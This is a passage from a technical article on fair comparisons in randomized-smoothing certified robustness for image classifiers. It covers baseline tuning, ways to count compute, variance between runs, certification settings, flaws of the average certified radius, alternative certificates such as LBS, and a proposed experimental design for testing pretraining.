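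None of the smoothing studies discussed so far repeats this experiment. Wu and colleagues varied the length of pretraining, but not of training from scratch. Longer training from scratch may help more with noise augmentation than in ordinary training, because the network gets fresh noise in every epoch and never sees exactly the same input twice, which may delay overfitting. But the training set still contains the same 50,000 photographs, and adding noise does not provide the variety of objects found in ImageNet.

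### Tuning the baseline

An experiment by Vaishnavi and colleagues gives an idea of how far a network can fall short of its potential when trained with an existing recipe. They trained a ResNeXt-29, another type of residual network, using SmoothMix with its published settings. At radius 0.5 it certified 53.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 57.4 percent for a ResNet-110. The same ResNeXt reached 58.3 percent when they trained it with their own method, Certified Robustness Transfer.

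Their method trains a new network, the student, to copy the outputs of a network that is already robust under noise, the teacher. For an image x with noise η drawn from N(0, σ²I), the loss is

‖z_φ(x + η) − z_θ(x + η)‖,

where z_φ and z_θ are the class probabilities given by the teacher and the student. The reasoning is simple. The student's average probability for the correct class equals the teacher's average minus the average difference between them. If the teacher does well on noisy images and the difference is small, the student must do well too.

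Both ResNeXt networks started from random weights and trained on the same images, so apart from chance variation, the training procedure accounts for the differences of 4.5 points at radius 0.5 and 6.1 points at radius 0.75. Better settings for SmoothMix might have closed some of the gap. The teacher may also have helped in a way that tuning could not, because its probabilities contain more information than a single label. If someone had compared a fine-tuned ResNeXt with the SmoothMix version, a gain of this size could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of pretraining.

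Unequal tuning has affected comparisons in a neighboring field, deterministic certified training, which certifies networks using mathematical bounds on their outputs instead of random sampling. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found that papers on these methods had used different training schedules and certification procedures, and had tuned the methods poorly. When they retrained the methods under common conditions and tuned each one systematically, almost all of them beat their published results, by margins comparable to the improvements usually reported for new methods. The advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank significantly under these conditions.

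This is a good reason to distrust untuned baselines in randomized smoothing, but we can't infer from it how much the advantage of fine-tuning would shrink. *CTBench* compares training methods with one another and doesn't test pretrained weights. Deterministic training also produces very different networks, so the importance of a setting may differ greatly between deterministic training and training for smoothing. When Vaishnavi and colleagues smoothed a ResNeXt trained with CROWN-IBP, a deterministic method, its average certified radius was 0.064, compared with 0.516 for their SmoothMix ResNeXt.

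The search for settings can also favor the from-scratch side, as it did in the 2019 SmoothAdv experiments.

### Three ways to count training cost

Comparing methods at equal computation requires deciding how to count pretraining. One could count only fine-tuning, add all the computation used for pretraining, or divide that computation among all the tasks that use the pretrained network. The training times from Vaishnavi and colleagues show that this choice can reverse a ranking. Their students are trained from random weights rather than fine-tuned, but the teacher's training can be counted in the same ways because the teacher, like a pretrained network, is trained once and can be reused.

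The example uses a RegNetX, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Training it directly with SmoothMix took 15.39 hours. Training it as a student took 3.44 hours, after 18.98 hours spent training the ResNet-110 teacher. The last column gives the number of SmoothMix epochs that would fit in each total time.

| What counts toward the student's cost | Student | SmoothMix | Cheaper | Equivalent SmoothMix epochs |
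|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3.44 h | 15.39 h | Student | 34 |
| Student and the whole teacher | 22.42 h | 15.39 h | SmoothMix | 218 |
| Student and one third of the teacher | 9.77 h | 15.39 h | Student | 95 |

Suppose the shared network takes P units of computation, each later task takes F, and training from scratch takes S. Reuse saves computation once the number of tasks exceeds P / (S − F). Here that is 18.98 / (15.39 − 3.44), or about 1.6, so reusing the teacher saves computation overall from the second such student onward.

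The choice of rule also determines how long the from-scratch baseline should train. It would get 34 epochs under the first rule, and probably perform badly, but 218 under the second, well beyond the standard 150. Researchers could follow either rule and truthfully report that they had matched the computation.

Vaishnavi and colleagues use the same teacher for three students and report a saving of 88 percent over training all three with SmoothMix. This figure assumes the teacher is already available, and including its training lowers the saving to 68 percent. They also tried a smaller teacher, a ResNet-20, for a ResNet-110 student. Training both took 10.07 hours, compared with 18.98 for training the ResNet-110 directly, and the average certified radius fell only from 0.550 to 0.540.

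On ImageNet, the saving in training computation came with a larger loss of robustness. With ResNet-18 teachers, the ResNet-50 students had average radii of 0.576 to 0.684, close to those of their teachers. ResNet-50 networks trained directly with the same three methods reached 0.653 to 0.820. Comparing the computation used to train two networks is of little use unless they are about equally robust.

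Sun and colleagues report that fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 classifier took one GPU-hour on an RTX 4090. Their whole procedure took about 19.5 GPU-hours, mostly spent finding the best noise level for each training image. Neither figure includes the original training of the ViT or the denoiser. ImageNet-21k has about 14 million images, so a single pass over it covers nearly twice as many images as the 150-epoch run on CIFAR-10.

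On ImageNet, the comparison of training time depends heavily on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or elapsed hours. Fine-tuning the classifier took 5.6 GPU-hours, while training Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 from scratch took roughly 288 GPU-hours on older, slower hardware. But the complete dual method took about 5,900 GPU-hours, because it had to certify the training images at several noise levels. Sun and colleagues report its total as 115.8 hours, which is elapsed time with up to 128 GPUs running in parallel.

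How to count training computation depends on the claim. For someone who can download a pretrained network, it is right to count only fine-tuning, since that is the only training they have to run. A comparison meant to show that pretraining uses computation more efficiently than training from scratch has to count the pretraining computation too, either in full or divided among a stated number of tasks. The same applies to a pretrained denoiser.

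### Variation between training runs

Two training runs with identical settings give different networks because the starting weights, image order and noise are random. Most papers on randomized smoothing report a single run. Vaishnavi and colleagues leave out error bars for certified accuracy, explaining that these would require training and certifying several networks and that most earlier papers left them out too.

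The variation can be large. Eight repeated trainings with noise augmentation on CIFAR-10 gave these accuracies for the smoothed classifier at radius 0:

| Noise level σ | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 85.1% | 0.6 points |
| 0.25 | 79.2% | 0.4 points |
| 0.50 | 67.4% | 1.8 points |

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. At σ = 0.50, this is about 2.5 points, so two networks trained in the same way could easily differ by 3 points. Detecting a true difference of 1 point, at twice its standard error, would take about 26 runs of each method at σ = 0.50 but only 2 at σ = 0.25. These numbers are approximate because eight runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The curves appeared to vary less at larger radii, where many of the claimed gains from fine-tuning lie.

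Certifying the same network again does not reveal this variation. In a related test on CIFAR-10, seven certifications of one trained network gave practically identical curves. A large test set and a large certification budget can therefore make the result for one network very precise without showing how well the training method usually performs.

Random variation between training runs does not explain every discrepancy. Qiu and colleagues reported two results six points apart for what appears to be the same set-up at σ = 0.25. If their network varied about as much between runs as these did, such variation would be extremely unlikely to produce a gap that large.

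Fine-tuned networks may vary less between runs than networks trained from scratch, since every run starts from the same pretrained weights. But pretraining is also random, and few groups have the resources to repeat it. A small spread across five fine-tuning runs would therefore show only that the result is stable for that particular set of pretrained weights. Five runs from scratch include all the randomness in training, so the two spreads measure different things.

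## How certification settings affect the comparison

The same network can get different published scores depending on how researchers certify it. They choose the number of noisy copies, the failure probability, the test images, the noise levels, the image size the radius refers to, and how to summarize the results. Several of these choices can shift a score by as much as the gains that papers attribute to fine-tuning. Most of the effects can be worked out with simple arithmetic, without running a network.

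### The number of noisy copies

CERTIFY's lower bound on p_A gets closer to the observed vote share as the number of noisy copies, N, grows. If the base classifier assigns all N copies to the same class, the bound is α^(1/N), so no image can have a certified radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). The table gives the certified radius, in multiples of σ, for four vote shares at α = 0.001. The last column assumes that p_A equals the vote share.

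| Share of votes for the class | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | No sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 2.36 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 3.09 |
| 100% | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 | unlimited |

Reducing the number of noisy copies per image from 100,000 to 10,000 shrinks the certified radius by only 0.03σ when the top class gets 80 percent of the votes, but by 0.61σ when the vote is unanimous. At σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius falls from 0.95 to 0.80, so a network that certified some images at radius 0.9 would certify none at that radius.

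The loss starts well before that limit. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.75 is 3σ. An image can be certified at that radius if the network misclassifies at most about 100 of 100,000 noisy copies, but only 3 of 10,000. Certified accuracy at radius 0.75 with 10,000 copies is therefore roughly what 100,000 copies would give at radius 0.81. Sun and colleagues, in their paper on the average certified radius, measured certified accuracy of 50.0 percent at radius 0.5 and 32.4 percent at radius 0.75 for a noise-trained ResNet-110 at this noise level. If accuracy keeps falling at the same rate beyond 0.75, using 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 would lower this network's certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by about 4 points.

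Certifying with fewer noisy copies of each input generally lowers a method's score. If a fine-tuned network certified with 10,000 copies beats a baseline certified with 100,000, the difference in copies cannot explain its lead, but it might explain a loss at a large radius.

The failure probability α has much less effect. At N = 100,000, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.91σ, and adds only about 0.01σ for an image whose top class gets 99 percent of the votes. The higher α also allows ten times as many wrong certificates.

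### The number of test images

If a network certifies a share p of n randomly chosen test images, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 64 percent, this is 4.8 points with 100 images, 2.1 with 500 and 0.5 with 10,000. The usual 95 percent interval for 100 images runs from about 55 to 73 percent, wide enough to include most improvements reported for ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) says that most evaluations of randomized smoothing have been limited to at most 1,000 images because sampling takes so much computation.

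Testing both networks on the same images reduces the error in their difference. Some images are easy for almost any network and others are hard for all of them, so a sample with too many easy images raises both scores. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared error. Let b be the share of images that only the first network certifies and c the share that only the second certifies. The difference in certified accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

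√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

Suppose two networks are tested on 500 images each, and one certifies 64 percent while the other certifies 60 percent. If each was tested on its own random sample, the standard error of the 4-point difference is 3.1 points, so the lead could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same images, and the first certified 35 that the second missed while the second certified 15 that the first missed, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the lead is nearly three times that.

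This calculation needs the result for each image. A table of percentages does not contain b and c, so a reader cannot make the paired comparison from a copied baseline, even when both papers used the same test images. Pairing also does not account for variation between training runs, because it compares two particular networks.

### One noise level or the best of several

A smoothed classifier has one noise level, but many tables list the best result at each radius from several classifiers with different noise levels. To show how much the noise level matters under the same training method, Sun and colleagues trained and certified a separate ResNet-110 with noise augmentation at each of three noise levels on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracies are in percent.

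| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1.00 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Best of the three | 81.3 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

The training method is the same in the bottom row and the σ = 0.50 row, but comparing them would suggest a gain of 12.6 points at radius 0, 4.3 at radius 0.5 and 6.0 at radius 2.0.

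The bottom row is useful to someone choosing the best network for a particular radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting results this way when the budget and failure probability are fixed. But no single classifier achieves every result in the row, and the one that reaches 81.3 percent at radius 0 gets zero at radius 1.0.

The user also cannot certify each image at several noise levels and keep the largest radius. The standard proof assumes that the classifier uses the same noise level σ on the original image and on the attacked one. If σ depends on the input, an attacker may be able to change it. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) calculated how little σ can vary. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, a certificate based on p_A cannot cover any nearby image whose noise level is less than 95.3 percent of the original's. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4 percent. Methods that choose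 σ for each image therefore need a different proof.

The reporting rule matters especially for a network trained on many noise levels, or for a classifier behind a diffusion denoiser that can handle all of them. A table for σ = 0.50 alone compares such a model with a network trained only at that level and doesn't show how well the model works at other levels. If the table instead reports the best result over several noise levels, the model is compared with a different single-noise network at each radius, although it needs only one set of weights. The same table favors the model if the baseline appears at only one noise level, because then only the multi-noise model can use less noise for small radii and more for large ones.

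Trying more noise levels also takes less compute for such a network, because each extra level requires only another certification run, while a conventional noise-trained baseline needs new training as well. A finer search can find a better σ, but it also makes the best score more likely to be high by chance. If ten candidates are equally good and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

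### Radii on enlarged images

If a CIFAR-10 image is enlarged for a vision transformer by repeating each pixel in a 7 × 7 block, Euclidean distances between images grow by a factor of 7. A certified radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to a radius of only about 0.07 on the original. On the original image, a change of size 0.5 can shift one color value by 127 of the 255 brightness levels, while a change of size 0.07 can shift it by only 18.

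If noise is added after enlargement, a network that averages each block also reduces that noise by the same factor. The next table shows both effects at N = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

| σ added after enlargement | Noise left after averaging each block | Largest radius on the enlarged image | Largest radius on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.91 | 0.27 |
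| 1.00 | 0.14 | 3.81 | 0.54 |

Even a perfect classifier could not certify a radius of 0.6 on the original image if noise with σ = 1.00 is added to the enlarged one. Certifying a radius of 1.0 on the original would require σ of at least 1.84 on the enlarged image. If an author adds noise after enlargement and lists the radii next to results for 32 × 32 images without converting them, the new method appears to tolerate changes seven times larger than those it was certified for.

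Smoother interpolation does not repeat pixels exactly, so the factor depends on the pattern of the change. The factor is still 7 for a uniform brightness shift.

### How the average certified radius can mislead

The average certified radius (ACR) avoids choosing a radius, but it combines images in a way that can favor a worse classifier. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues began with an extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same class. With K classes, it can choose one that contains at least 1/K of the test images. It labels these correctly under any noise, so each gets the largest radius that the budget allows. The average over the whole test set is therefore at least

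(σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)) grows without limit, so a classifier that has learned nothing can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Its ACR exceeds any target M once N is larger than log α / log Φ(MK/σ). The published proof prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem still holds.

The constant classifier often needs an impractical number of samples to reach a high ACR. With ten equally common classes and σ = 1.0, an ACR of 1.0 would take about 10²⁴ noisy copies per image. Raising σ is a much easier way to increase ACR, because noise doesn't change the constant classifier's prediction. At N = 100,000 its ACR is 0.38σ, so σ = 2.5 gives 0.95, higher than any CIFAR-10 result in the paper. Comparing methods at the same σ prevents this inflation. Certified accuracy also makes it obvious, since the constant classifier never scores above 10 percent.

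A second example shows that the budget can change a ranking even at ordinary values. It uses σ = 1, α = 0.001 and two equally common classes. One classifier always predicts the same class, while the other predicts the correct class with probability 0.9 on every image.

| N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

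The constant classifier has the higher average certified radius at N = 50, the lower at N = 100, and the higher again from N = 200 upward. At N = 100,000 its average is about 1.9, even though it misclassifies half the images. The other classifier gets every image right, each with a certified radius of nearly 1.3.

An easy way to raise the average certified radius is to make the network even more reliable on images it already classifies well, because Φ⁻¹ gets steeper as p_A rises above 0.5. A small increase in p_A raises the radius by σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) times that increase, where φ is the standard normal density. This multiplier is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999. An image with p_A below 0.5 contributes nothing to the average.

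Researchers have relied heavily on ACR. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers published at four leading machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2024, all proposing general methods for randomized smoothing with the standard certificate. Ten customized the network and claimed a new best result. Eight of those reported ACR, and seven based the claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The diffusion-denoiser paper by Carlini and colleagues and the DMAE paper by Wu and colleagues were among those that did not use ACR.

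### Reaching the best average by neglecting hard images

To test whether the metric rewards neglect in practice, Sun and colleagues changed ordinary noise augmentation in three ways:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, they discarded training images on which the network's p_A was below 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91 percent of the images at σ = 0.25, 80 percent at σ = 0.5 and 58 percent at σ = 1.0.
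2. Every ten epochs, they estimated each remaining image's radius from 16 noisy copies and sampled images with larger radii more often.
3. When the network classified a noisy copy correctly, they searched for noise of the same length that would make it fail, and trained on that noise instead.

The network rarely misclassifies easy images under random noise, so it learns little from them. The third change makes these images more useful for training and does not alter copies that the network already misclassifies.

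The resulting networks had the highest ACR at all three noise levels. At σ = 0.5, they exceeded both ordinary noise augmentation and the previous leader, CAT-RS, which also treats easy and hard images differently.

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
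| The three changes above | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The new method's ACR was 35 percent higher than that of noise augmentation, but its accuracy at radius 0 was 9.4 points lower. Its lead over CAT-RS was negligible at σ = 0.25, with an ACR of 0.564 against 0.562, and three repeated runs of the new method averaged 0.561. The lead was clear only at σ = 1.0, at 0.844 against 0.815. On ImageNet the method's ACR was slightly below the best. Still, the method matched years of more elaborate work, which is good evidence that a network can get a high ACR without doing well on hard images.

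Discarding those images lowered accuracy at radius 0 much more at σ = 1.0 than at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone raised the ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and barely changed accuracy at radius 0, which went from 81.3 to 81.2 percent. The search for harmful noise, used alone, lowered that accuracy to 76.7 percent. At σ = 1.0, where far more images were removed, discarding alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5 to 46.8 percent.

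The gains at large radii are real, and for someone who needs a radius of 1.5, a certified accuracy of 29.0 percent is much better than 9.4 percent. Sun and colleagues also say explicitly that the field has made progress. But the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a gain at one radius can hide a loss at another. This matters for pretraining, whose benefit may also vary with the radius. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of mixed-noise pretraining with training from scratch, for instance, the pretrained network was better at small radii and worse at large ones.

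### Reporting the distribution of p_A

For comparisons across budgets, Sun and colleagues propose instead reporting how p_A is distributed over the test set. They plot a curve showing, for each probability p from 0.5 to 1, the share of images on which the base classifier returns the correct class with probability at least p. A network whose curve is higher everywhere is better at that noise level, whatever the budget or failure probability.

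The curve requires no extra computation, because CERTIFY already counts the votes. Readers can also use it to work out results for other settings. Suppose the original evaluation used 100,000 copies with α = 0.001, and a user can run only 100, with α = 0.01. At σ = 1.0, the user then needs a p_A of about 0.81 to certify a radius of 0.5. The network trained with the three changes reaches this level on 31.6 percent of CIFAR-10 images, so that is its expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5 percent under the original settings. Readers can also convert a published accuracy curve into an approximate distribution of p_A.

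Often neither network is better at every value of p_A, and a single average would hide this. Noise augmentation was best for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the network with the highest ACR was the worst of those tested when p_A was below about 0.75.

Comparing distributions of p_A still requires matching the other settings. A p_A of 0.9 corresponds to a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0, so curves for different noise levels are not directly comparable. Nor are curves directly comparable when one paper adds noise before enlarging the images and another adds it afterwards. The measured curve also becomes unreliable when p_A is very close to 1, because even 100,000 correct votes cannot rule out an error rate of about 7 in 100,000.

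### Results under other certificates

Every radius so far has come from the same theorem. Other methods calculate the radius differently, so a larger one may be due to the calculation rather than a more robust network.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) obtained larger radii by measuring the network under two kinds of noise. The standard proof assumes the worst classifier that has the measured p_A. Double sampling also measures Q_A, the probability of the correct class under a second noise distribution, and considers only classifiers that match both. This rules out some of the worst cases, so the guaranteed radius cannot shrink if the probabilities are exact.

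The calculation finds the lowest probability the correct class could have after an attack. If this probability stays above one half for every change up to a given length, that length is a valid radius. Li and colleagues allow for sampling error in both probabilities and for numerical error in the integrals, so the guarantee needs no special assumption about the network. However, their theorem that the radius can grow with the square root of the number of input values assumes that the base classifier makes essentially no errors within a certain distance of the image. They found that sampling error quickly suppresses this growth in practice.

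Double sampling also changes the smoothed classifier, because the main noise comes from a generalized Gaussian distribution. This noise has the same root-mean-square length as ordinary Gaussian noise but a different spread of lengths. A fine-tuned network certified this way may therefore beat a conventionally certified baseline because of the noise, the second measurement or the network's own accuracy. Both radii are valid, but comparing the networks requires certifying both with the same method.

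The problem is more serious for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS). *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) introduced LBS to avoid running the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image. LBS runs the network once on the clean image, approximates the network's internal features by a linear function of the noise, and treats the class scores as Gaussian under this approximation. It then replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Finally, it draws N samples from the Dirichlet, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and puts a lower bound on that frequency into the usual radius formula.

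The confidence bound covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behavior under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet step is accurate when the scores vary little, but their error bound contains an unspecified constant and does not cover the linear approximation. That approximation assumes small noise, but the noise vectors used in smoothing are typically many times longer than the certified radii. Lin and colleagues also do not subtract any approximation error from p_A before calculating the radius.

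Their own results suggest that the error is very large. They certified a ResNet-110 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5 with both methods:

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampling | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LBS | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

A radius of 1.0 at this noise level requires a p_A of at least 0.977. LBS puts 75.2 percent of the images above that threshold, while sampling the network directly found essentially none. With 100,000 copies, sampling error cannot explain the difference. The LBS figures therefore cannot be valid certificates for the ordinary smoothed version of this network, despite the paper's claim to preserve the formal guarantee. If they appeared in the same column as standard results, a clean-trained network would seem to beat every noise-trained one.

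Deterministic certificates apply to the network itself, without added noise. The *LipNeXt* networks limit how much their output can change for a given change in the input, so one run on an image gives a radius with no sampling error or failure probability. Hu and colleagues certified 22.4 percent of ImageNet images at radius 1.0 with a two-billion-parameter network.

| Certificate | What the researchers measure | What the guarantee depends on |
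|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | Votes under Gaussian noise | A chance of at most α that the bound is wrong |
| Double sampling | Votes under two noise distributions | Valid confidence intervals for both, with numerical error included |
| LBS | One clean run and samples from an approximate distribution | The accuracy of approximations whose error it leaves out of the radius |
| *LipNeXt* | One clean run | A proven limit on how fast the network's output can change |

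### The cost of certification

Many of the shortcuts are meant to save computation. At one noise level, certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images (5 percent of the test set) with 100,000 noisy copies each takes 50 million forward passes, and certifying the full test set takes a billion. Training a network on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs processes 7.5 million images. A training step includes a backward pass and takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass alone, so training is equivalent to about 22.5 million forward passes. Certifying the 500 images therefore takes more than twice as much computation as training the network.

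Lin and colleagues report that standard certification took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a ResNet-110 and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with a ViT-B/16. At those speeds, 500 images take about 80 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 17 hours on ImageNet. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 27 hours, and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 71 days. Certifying at three noise levels triples these times, and repeating the experiment with five trained networks multiplies them by another five.

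The same 50 million passes could instead certify 5,000 images with 10,000 copies each. For a score near 64 percent, this would cut the standard error from 2.1 points to 0.7. At σ = 0.5, using fewer copies per image would lower the certified accuracy of a noise-trained ResNet-110 at radius 0.5 by less than 1 point, but it would reduce the largest radius that can be certified from 1.9 to 1.6. The better use of the computation therefore depends on the radii being compared.

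## What a fair comparison would require

Whether a comparison is fair depends on the question behind it. A comparison that helps someone choose a classifier to deploy may not isolate the effect of pretraining. Work on fine-tuning for randomized smoothing mixes three questions:

- Does pretraining help when everything else is equal?
- Does a new fine-tuning method beat plain fine-tuning on noisy images from the same weights?
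- Which system should a user with a given budget deploy?

Each question requires researchers to keep different things the same.

| | Effect of pretraining | Effect of a fine-tuning method | Choice of a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Differ | Same | Free |
| Architecture, size and any denoiser | Same | Same | Free |
| Training loss | Same | Differs | Free |
| Learning rate and similar settings | Tuned for each start | Tuned for each method | Free |
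| Training computation | Same, at several levels | Same | Within the user's budget |
| Certification | Same | Same | Same radius, image scale and failure probability |

A fair comparison requires tuning the learning rate equally carefully for each method, rather than using the same rate for both. A rate high enough to train a randomly initialized network quickly can destroy the features of a pretrained one.

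A test of a new fine-tuning method should give the plain baseline as much computation as the new method uses. If the method runs the network several times per training image to search for harmful noise, the baseline should get the same number of runs, through extra epochs or extra noisy copies of each image. In their study of the average certified radius, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary noise augmentation on four noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, the usual number for newer methods. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, this baseline certified 45.7 percent of test images. Their ablation lists 42.8 percent for noise augmentation at the same settings, the same result as Cohen and colleagues' original network, which was trained on single copies. The extra copies may explain the difference, although variation between runs could also produce a gap this large.

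The methods must also start from the same components. Sun and colleagues compared dual smoothing, which picks a noise level for each image, with Multiscale, an earlier method with the same aim. They had fine-tuned the classifier for dual smoothing, whereas Multiscale used a fine-tuned denoiser. Dual smoothing certified 45.3 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, and Multiscale certified 39.2 percent. With an off-the-shelf classifier, dual smoothing certified 41.3 percent, so about two thirds of its lead appeared only after fine-tuning. Running both methods with the same denoiser and classifier would have shown how much the choice of noise level contributed.

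### Separating the weights from the data and the training time

The pretraining experiment needs an architecture that trains well from random weights on a small dataset. A ResNet-110 on 32 × 32 images is a practical choice because many published results use it. Group normalization would be better than batch normalization because it avoids the shift in batch statistics that affected Qiu and colleagues' networks.

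The network would train on noisy CIFAR-10 images with each of three initializations: random weights, weights pretrained on clean 32 × 32-pixel ImageNet images, and weights pretrained on noisy versions of those images. Both kinds of pretraining would last 90 epochs.

A fair comparison would include separate runs of 15, 150, 600 and 2,400 epochs from both pretrained and random weights. Fifteen epochs is a typical length for fine-tuning, and 150 is the standard recipe from scratch. Pretraining for 90 epochs on ImageNet processes as many images as about 2,300 epochs on CIFAR-10, so the longest run from random weights uses about as much computation as pretraining plus 150 epochs of fine-tuning. The extra epochs should go into the stage with the high learning rate, as in He and colleagues' object-detection experiments. If the network trained from scratch is still improving between 600 and 2,400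 epochs, it needs an even longer schedule to rule out training time as the explanation for the remaining gap.

A fourth arm would train a randomly initialized network on a mixture of noisy ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, with a separate output layer for each dataset. It would process the same images, as many times and at the same noise level, as the noise-pretrained network does during pretraining and 150 epochs of fine-tuning. The two training runs would differ only in the order of the images and the learning-rate schedule.

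| Comparison | What differs | What a gap would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-pretrained and random, both at 150 epochs | Starting weights, with the data and computation behind them | The benefit to someone who can download the weights |
| Clean-pretrained at 150 epochs and random at 2,400 | Starting weights and the data behind them | The benefit that longer training on CIFAR-10 does not replace |
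| Noise-pretrained and clean-pretrained at the same length | Noise in the pretraining images | The benefit of adding noise before fine-tuning |
| Mixed training and random at 2,400 epochs | Extra images and labels | The value of the data without a separate pretraining stage |
| Noise-pretrained at 150 epochs and mixed training | Order of the images | The benefit of pretraining as a separate stage |

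Suppose the two pretrained networks score the same, 8 points above the random network at 150 epochs. If training the random network for 2,400 epochs gains 3 of those points, and mixed training gains the other 5, then training time accounts for 3 points and the ImageNet data for 5. Pretraining as a separate stage would have added no points, though downloading the weights would still save the user a great deal of training.

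The whole experiment should run at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, since the gain from pretraining in Qiu and colleagues' study shrank sharply as the noise increased.

### Tuning, seeds and validation images

Each arm should get the same number of tuning trials of the same length. A reasonable minimum would be eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay at each noise level, spread around the values that usually work for that kind of initialization. If the best learning rate is the highest or lowest one tried, the search should continue in that direction. Publicly released weights have already benefited from someone else's tuning, which is another reason to pretrain the networks within the experiment.

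Researchers should choose settings on images they will not use for the final certification. For CIFAR-10, they can set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. Choosing on the test images favors whichever side tries more settings. In the earlier example of equally good candidates, the best of 10 looked about 1.5 points better than it was. The best of 100 would look about 2.5 points better, so the larger search would gain about one point from luck alone.

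Validation doesn't need as many noisy copies of each image as full certification. In their work on dual smoothing, Sun and colleagues found that 100 copies per training image were enough to choose noise levels with little loss in the final results. With 1,000 copies each, a ResNet-110 could process 500 validation images in under a minute.

Five runs per arm, each with a different random seed, would give a useful estimate of the variation between runs. If the spread matches that measured earlier for noise augmentation at radius 0, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.25 points at σ = 0.25 and 1.1 points at σ = 0.5. Five runs could therefore be enough to detect a 3-point effect at either noise level, but not a 1-point effect at σ = 0.5. Each run in a pretrained arm should repeat the pretraining with a new seed, so that both arms include all the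 randomness in training.

### Test images in the pretraining data

A pretrained network may already have trained on some of the test images. The risk is greatest with large web collections, such as the two billion image–text pairs behind Jang and colleagues' ImageNet classifier. A network that has memorized an image may classify noisy copies of it more reliably than noisy copies of a new image. A fair comparison should therefore check for test images in the pretraining data, including the data used to train any pretrained denoiser.

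An exact file comparison will miss resized or compressed copies. A better check is to shrink the images in both datasets to the same resolution, use a separate network to find the nearest pretraining images for each test image, and have a person inspect the closest pairs. Researchers can then report certified accuracy with and without the duplicated test images.

The share of test images with duplicates in the pretraining data limits how much memorization can raise the score. If 2 percent of the test images have duplicates, and the network would have certified 60 percent of those anyway, memorization can add at most 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 percentage points. That could explain many of the smaller gains, but not a 10-point gain. If the pretraining data are private, it is safest to test on images created after those data were collected.

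### Certifying enough images in the same way

Researchers should certify all the networks with the standard procedure, using N = 100,000, α = 0.001 and the same three noise levels. They should add the noise to the original 32 × 32 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, before any enlargement. If one arm gets an additional noise level, the others should get it too. Researchers should also name the main radius in advance, because comparing networks at ten radii gives ten chances for one to lead by luck.

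Many papers already follow most of these certification settings. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) used the same N and α on the full CIFAR-10 test set and on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet images. But results on different sets of 500 images cannot be compared image by image, so authors should publish the list of images they used.

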